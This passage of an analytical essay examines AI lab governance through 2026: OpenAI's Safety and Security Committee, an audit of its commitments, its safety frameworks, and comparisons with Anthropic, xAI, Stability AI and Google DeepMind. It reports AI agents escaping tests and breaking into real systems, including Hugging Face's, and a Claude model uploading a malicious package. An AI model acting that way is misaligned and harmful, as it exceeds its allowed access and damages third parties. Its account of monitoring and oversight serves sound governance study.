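| Christiano's appointment | The Foundation | The memorandum, which required another director who serves only the nonprofit, but not a safety expert |

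There is no public evidence that any part of the response began with an order from the SSC. In its August announcements, OpenAI presented the slowdown as its own choice and didn't mention the committee. But the committee was receiving briefings and may have pressed for a longer pause in private, and managers may have acted because they expected an order.

The same uncertainty surrounds GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI decided not to release in September.

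### The critics' audit

Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's conduct up to early September against 20 commitments in the memorandum. It marked five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting eight more. It called three "potentially noncompliant", one partly met and one uncertain, and said it was too early to judge the other two. It found no definite breach, which is a fairly mild verdict from a group so critical of the restructuring.

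One of the three potential breaches concerns the directors' duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. The audit argues that the Hugging Face incident raises doubts about whether they complied. This is its weakest complaint, because a bad safety decision doesn't show that anyone was thinking about profit. The duty also applies only to directors, and staff far below them made the known decisions in June and July.

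The complaint about the nonprofit's staffing is stronger. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive by September. The audit found several hires for grantmaking but no public evidence of anyone overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said at the trial that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

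Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so it would be unfair to read this as giving up oversight. The SSC can also borrow staff from the company, but they would presumably return to the managers whose work they had been checking. NASA's safety staff were in much the same position when the shuttle programme paid for their work.

The audit is now partly out of date on the overlap between the two boards. Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline for a second director who serves only the nonprofit. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the restructuring's first year, accepts that OpenAI met this requirement but says it did not fulfill the intent behind it. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board.

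Some of those directors also have business with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, run Nubank and BNY, two banks that are OpenAI customers. Adam D'Angelo, one of the SSC's original members, runs Quora, whose Poe service is another large customer. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman is the only director who is part of management. The memorandum lets the company's board decide whether commercial ties compromise a director's independence.

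### Two frameworks and a disputed team

In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which Not For Private Gain calls a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. This complaint is the most technical in the audit and may be the most important legally.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered only in some cases |
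| Model that reaches a Critical threshold | Further development stops until safeguards are in place | No matching commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Internal Safety Advisory Group | Judges threats, thresholds and safeguards | No matching role |
| Fines under California's SB 53 | Not the document OpenAI wrote for the law | Up to $1 million per violation |

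OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while a newer document covers the company's legal duties. This division is reasonable, but it means OpenAI can break some of its most demanding promises without risking a fine under SB 53.

The Hugging Face incident might fall under even the narrower framework. According to OpenAI, that framework covers internal models in some cases "with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". Agents that escape from a test and break into other systems seem close to that wording, although a court might read it differently.

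The Preparedness Framework was also out of date. OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, before the restructuring, and had promised to review it at least once a year. OpenAI had intended to specify safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level. By September 2026, according to the audit, it had designated Astra as Critical without specifying those safeguards and was still working them out. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework.

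*OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI denies that it disbanded that team. Both could be describing the same reorganisation, since a company can move a team's members and duties elsewhere and say that the work continues. Outsiders can't tell whether the people doing the work kept the same authority and access, which matters more than whether the team was formally disbanded. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure in July.

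### Three dismissals and four outside assessors

In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead the work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed the SSC directly and warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

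By their account, the employment dispute was about contacts with outside organisations and Wang's access to an executive's email. They say that they followed the rules in force at the time, that Wang had permission for the access and reported a mistaken click within minutes, and that none of them leaked a story to the press. This is only their side, and OpenAI may have had good reasons. But the SSC relies on people like them to tell it when something is wrong, and it will learn of fewer problems if their colleagues now think they could lose their jobs for talking to outsiders.

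The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop outside auditors, but it didn't. On 16 November OpenAI announced the first "embedded assessments", in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

Embedded assessors could ease the usual trade-off between independence and information, because they work for someone else but can see what happens inside OpenAI. The company has set protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. How well the arrangement works depends largely on whether assessors can publish findings the company dislikes and take them directly to the SSC.

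### What governments can enforce

California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards. Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, Axios reported.

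California has the most leverage of these because its attorney general can enforce the memorandum in court. Investigators can also demand the records that would show what the SSC knew in June. The FTC's inquiry is about harm to consumers, and an attack on another company fits that less well.

Three states have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

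| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

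In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI disputes this. Fines under the California and New York laws reach only $1 million for a first violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. A lawsuit that forced OpenAI to disclose its internal decisions would probably worry it more.

These laws mainly enforce disclosure and companies' voluntary promises. None of the duties listed above requires a company to have a body that can stop a release, as the SSC can. The Illinois audits come closest to an outside check because developers can't skip them, but they won't start until 2028.

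Lehane writes that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" and asks Congress for mandatory standards. OpenAI now supports all three state laws and has endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessors. It says it reconsidered some of those bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. This roughly matches Coffee's theory, which predicts that alarming events build support for rules that had lacked it.

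One of OpenAI's proposals would require a developer to notify any organisation whose security its models get past during development or testing. This is sensible, but it would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI notified Hugging Face soon after it learned that its own agents were responsible, and it lacked the monitoring to find out sooner.

### The first mission report

The company's first annual report on its mission, which the memorandum requires, was due around late October 2026. Not For Private Gain had not found one by early September.

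The group asked that the report disclose when the SSC had delayed models, what staff and money it had, and how it learned of the incidents before the Hugging Face attack. It also wanted OpenAI to define "safety and security". The memorandum requires none of this, so the report could leave the SSC out.

### After a boardroom fight and after a safety incident

OpenAI has reformed its safety checks twice under pressure, first after the leadership crisis of November 2023 and then after the Hugging Face incident.

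| Criterion | Reforms after the leadership crisis | Reforms after the safety incident |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The SSC gained the power to delay releases | Staff gained clearer rules for stopping runs, and models face review before internal use |
| Independence | Altman left the SSC | Christiano joined it from outside the company's board, and outside assessors began work |
| Information | The SSC got briefings, and staff got a hotline | Monitors cover far more training and testing, but the dismissals may discourage staff from speaking |
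| Resources | An AI safety expert became chair, while two specialist teams closed | Monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it watches, but the SSC has no known staff of its own |
| Durability | The board could undo the changes until the memorandum protected the SSC | The company can change most of the new rules |
| Use when it was needed | Two formal delays by May 2026 | Training stopped in August and again in September |

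The second set of reforms fits its cause much better than the 2023 set. Staff had missed warnings, so OpenAI added monitors, alerts and rules for acting on them. In 2023 the dispute was over whether directors could trust Altman, and OpenAI responded with new directors, policies and a hotline. The SSC proved the most valuable result of that crisis, although it came six months after the firing and was less obviously a response to it.

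The pressure in 2026 also came from different people than in 2023. In November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave unless the board gave way to Altman. In 2026, according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. Attorneys general and a company that OpenAI's models had attacked were also asking questions. Management could hardly treat this pressure as a dispute over who should run OpenAI.

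The safety incident did more to improve how OpenAI contains its models day to day, while the leadership crisis eventually did more to increase the power of people outside management. It is still unclear from either event what happens when the SSC and Altman disagree about something expensive. The August slowdown was costly, but management says the slowdown was its own decision.

The new rules are about as secure as the SSC was at the end of 2024. Two years of competition could weaken a 30-minute rule or a review before staff use without any announcement. OpenAI could make that harder by writing the rules into its Frontier Governance Framework, where breaking them would risk a fine. California's attorney general could also ask to include them in any settlement, much as the memorandum included the SSC.

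## Comparison with Anthropic, xAI and other labs

Comparing OpenAI with its rivals gives a rough idea of what would have happened to its safety checks if the board had never fired Sam Altman. If checks also weakened at labs where nobody had tried to remove the chief executive, competition and the need for capital may explain more of the weakening at OpenAI than the leadership crisis does.

Anthropic is the closest match to OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, it sells similar products, and it needs the same chips and similarly large sums of money. But it has had no public fight over who runs the company.

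### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), and a group of outsiders called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its directors. The trust holds Class T stock, a special class with no claim on profits. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust could at first elect one of five directors, and later three, as time passed or the company raised more money. It can now elect four of seven. The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its managers and investors, with no equity in the company.

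The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't order the company to hold back a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's share prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic wrote that it expected them to deal with long-range questions, such as whether its leaders had good reason to test models carefully for catastrophic risks.

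Suppose Anthropic's trustees think a finished model is dangerous, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wants to release it. The trustees could ask the directors they chose to vote for a delay. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, but the model might be on sale before the new directors had read the test results. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release itself.

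For much of 2026 the trust didn't have a working majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. In early October that left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and a director elected by investors. As chief executive, Amodei normally breaks a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat. They had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis, only in mid-April, so all four seats were full for at most seven weeks.

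It is also hard to tell how secure the trust is. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. But under the certificate of incorporation that loops examined, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. Any provision for overriding the trustees was therefore probably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, also noted on 22 October that the trust's terms were undisclosed.

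### The founders' 50.1%

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus, divides power among five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| F | The seven founders, through a company they own together | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
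| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9% on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |

The public can't outvote the founders, however many shares it buys. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that founders can keep their say over the controlling vote even after giving away 98% of their shares. If most of the founders can't agree, the votes from their special share are split in the same proportions as those from the public's shares. The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

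Investors had elected one director before the listing, but the founders' votes now decide the seats that the trust doesn't fill, which is almost the reverse of a rescue in which investors take over. Kaplan and Stromberg found a similar pattern in venture capital contracts, where investors usually gave up their special rights when a company listed on good terms.

Anthropic's backers still have financial influence. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company has committed $417 billion to future computing and infrastructure leases. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Google has no ordinary vote, but those targets could make it more expensive for Anthropic to delay a major model.

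### Doubts about the trust, and Anthropic's reply

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. On this reading, Anthropic's employees could vote in a dispute, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to leave during its crisis. They might well protect the trust, since many joined because of the company's reputation for caution, but a dispute over a valuable release could also affect the value of their own shares.

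Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In late October its four members were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, who is known for that work, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's SSC.

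Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which could preserve the company's mission or make the trustees less independent. Frazier also found no explicit rule in the prospectus giving the board the final say on whether to release a dangerous model.

Anthropic says in its prospectus, quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders' votes protect the company from shareholders who want faster releases, but this protects safety only while the founders are cautious.

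The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. It used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The safety committee has no executives, which is better than the first version of OpenAI's committee in 2024, but there is no public record of Anthropic's committee delaying anything.

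### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is its published safety framework. The first version, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic keeps a public log of the changes since then (Anthropic, 2026).

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three, after Anthropic finished one round three days late |
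| 2.2, May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders no longer among the threats that the next security standard had to cover |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trust gets regular briefings, can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers |
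| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic changed the security standard eight days before first applying it to a model. Removing a threat from a standard just before a deadline makes the deadline easier to meet, though Anthropic called the revision minor.

The February rewrite mattered most because it removed the commitment to pause. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since a careful lab that pauses alone could fall behind less careful ones. Anthropic also turned one demanding security standard into an industry-wide recommendation, but it did not lower any safeguards already in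 place, so the immediate effect on its models was probably small.

OpenAI used much the same argument to defend its restructuring. The argument may be right about a particular lab, but every lab can make it about every other lab, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of abandoning many earlier commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the rewrite, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter says Anthropic employees had never described the old policy as conditional on what other labs did. Expecting to revise a policy is different from treating it as binding only if competitors adopt it too, and readers of the 2023 version could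 reasonably have thought the promise to pause was firm.

The trust gained useful powers two months later. Choosing who checks a Risk Report is a safeguard, because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick friendly ones. But the trust can't use a bad review to stop a release. Anthropic's checks therefore provided better information in 2026 but became less durable, since a central promise had lasted less than two and a half years.

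### The break-ins and the November delay

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four safety incidents of its own, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

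Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, similar to OpenAI's outside assessors. He had proposed this in an earlier essay as the first step of an industry-wide plan. Anthropic went further on 30 November by delaying pre-training, the first and largest stage of building its next model, until at least January, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It also moved more than 100 staff to safety work and expected to lose six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

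No public record shows that the trust, the board or its safety committee ordered any of these steps, in response to the break-ins or afterwards, though they may have pressed for them in private. Amodei presents the steps as voluntary and hopes to "formalize" them over time. In early December the July version of the safety policy was still current (Anthropic, 2026), so Anthropic had not yet written the delay into it.

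The delay complicates the competitive argument for dropping the pause commitment. Nine months after deciding that a binding promise to stop was unwise unless its rivals joined, Anthropic chose to slow down without such a promise. The company might say this is why it wanted discretion. A six-week delay is also much easier to sustain than an open-ended stop. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so investors did not obviously punish caution, although one day's share price is weak evidence of why they bought.

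### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. By May 2024, xAI had given up that status, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI merged with the social network X in 2025, and in February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller, so the acquisition did not give anyone independent authority over him.

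xAI still has a published safety framework, although it missed its own deadline of May 2025 for the final version by more than three months. As Stelling and colleagues found, that version weakened several commitments. xAI has also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code, and California's SB 53 applies to large developers like it. There's no public sign of an internal body that could stop a release over Musk's objection.

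The restraints that have visibly worked came from outside. In January 2026, xAI restricted the image feature of its chatbot, Grok, as authorities in Britain and California opened investigations. By then, users had already made Grok produce sexualised images of real people, including children.

xAI is therefore some evidence that a lab can lose safety checks without a leadership crisis. It is weaker evidence about competition, because its formal checks were thin from the start and one person could remove them without needing an excuse.

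### Stability AI

The closest parallel to OpenAI's crisis is at Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024. Coatue, one of its main investors, had urged him to resign the previous autumn. Mostaque said he still held a majority of the votes and was leaving to work on decentralised AI. But the company was losing money quickly and reportedly owed suppliers about $100 million, so it needed investors even if he controlled the vote.

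In June 2024, a group that included Coatue and Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, invested about $80 million in Stability AI. Parker became executive chairman, and Prem Akkaraju, who had run a visual effects company, became chief executive. Suppliers reportedly forgave most of what Stability owed them. The change in leadership resembles both Aghion and Bolton's model, in which investors take control in a bad year, and Travis Kalanick's departure from Uber.

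Stability laid off about a tenth of its staff that April, and several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion had already left. No public record was found of how many safety staff left or whether the new owners changed anyone's power to stop a release. The same month, Stability joined other AI companies in promising to keep images of child sexual abuse out of its training data, and in July 2025 it banned users from making sexually explicit material. Both policies address real harms, but people can download many of its models and run them on their own computers, where a usage policy is hard to enforce.

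Stability wasn't building the most advanced general-purpose systems, so it had less need for a body like the SSC. Its case shows how a cash shortage can shift control to investors, but offers little evidence of how that shift affects safety checks.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes. Google promised an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014 but never named its members, and in 2021 it ended years of talks about giving the lab more legal independence. The lab has had a published safety framework since 2024 and has internal review councils, but no outside body can veto its releases. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition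 for leadership in AI. None of these changes followed a leadership crisis. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies during tests.

### The labs side by side

The table covers the period from late 2023 to late 2026. "No record" means that there is no clear public evidence of a change.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Stability AI | Google DeepMind |
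|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Leadership crisis, then safety incident | Safety incidents | Safety incidents | Leadership and cash crisis | Safety incident |
| Main reform | New board, SSC and restructuring | Founders' share and rewritten safety policy | End of benefit status, sale to SpaceX | New managers and refinancing | Published safety framework |
| Who gained control rights | New directors, and shareholders through a limited vote to remove directors | The trust, then the founders | Nobody independent of Musk | New investors | Nobody |
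| Authority | Stronger over releases, weaker over the wider business | Trust elects more directors, but no duty to pause | Weaker | No record | No record |
| Independence | Mixed | Mixed | No record | No record | No record |
| Information | Stronger | Stronger | Slightly stronger | No record | Stronger on paper |
| Resources | Mixed | Stronger, with over 100 staff moved to safety | No record | No record | No record |
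| Durability | Stronger for the SSC, weak for internal rules | Weaker for the safety policy | Weaker | No record | Weaker for the weapons promise |
| Use | Two formal SSC delays, and pauses in training | Six-week delay announced by management | Image tool restricted amid investigations | No record | No record |

Competition looks like the best explanation for the labs' weaker promises. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax some safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar ones. Anthropic took a comparable position ten months later without a boardroom fight, and Google made a similar argument in its weapons announcement. So OpenAI would probably have softened some of its commitments even if Altman had never been fired.

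Anthropic's fundraising is evidence that OpenAI's need for money explains its uncapped shares better than it explains the December 2024 plan to end nonprofit control. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, while the number of directors its trust could elect rose from one to four. Investors will evidently put enormous sums into a lab where outsiders choose most of the board. But Anthropic never capped its investors' returns and its trust had no direct power over releases, so its investors had less to object to than OpenAI's.

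### What five labs can prove

A comparison of only five labs provides very little statistical evidence. If checks had weakened only at OpenAI and Stability AI, the two labs with leadership crises, there would still be a one-in-ten probability of that match occurring by chance, because there are ten ways to pick two labs from five. The actual record is much less clear, and most of the entries for Stability AI are blank.

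Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause without a leadership crisis, so such a crisis isn't necessary for a lab to weaken an important check. This case doesn't show whether the crisis at OpenAI made its safety checks weaker.

The labs also watch one another. Anthropic's founders saw OpenAI's board dismiss its chief executive in 2023, and they may have wanted 50.1% of the votes partly to avoid something similar, though there's no direct evidence that they did. If they did, Anthropic doesn't show what a lab would do without the OpenAI crisis, and comparing the two companies would understate the importance of the crisis.
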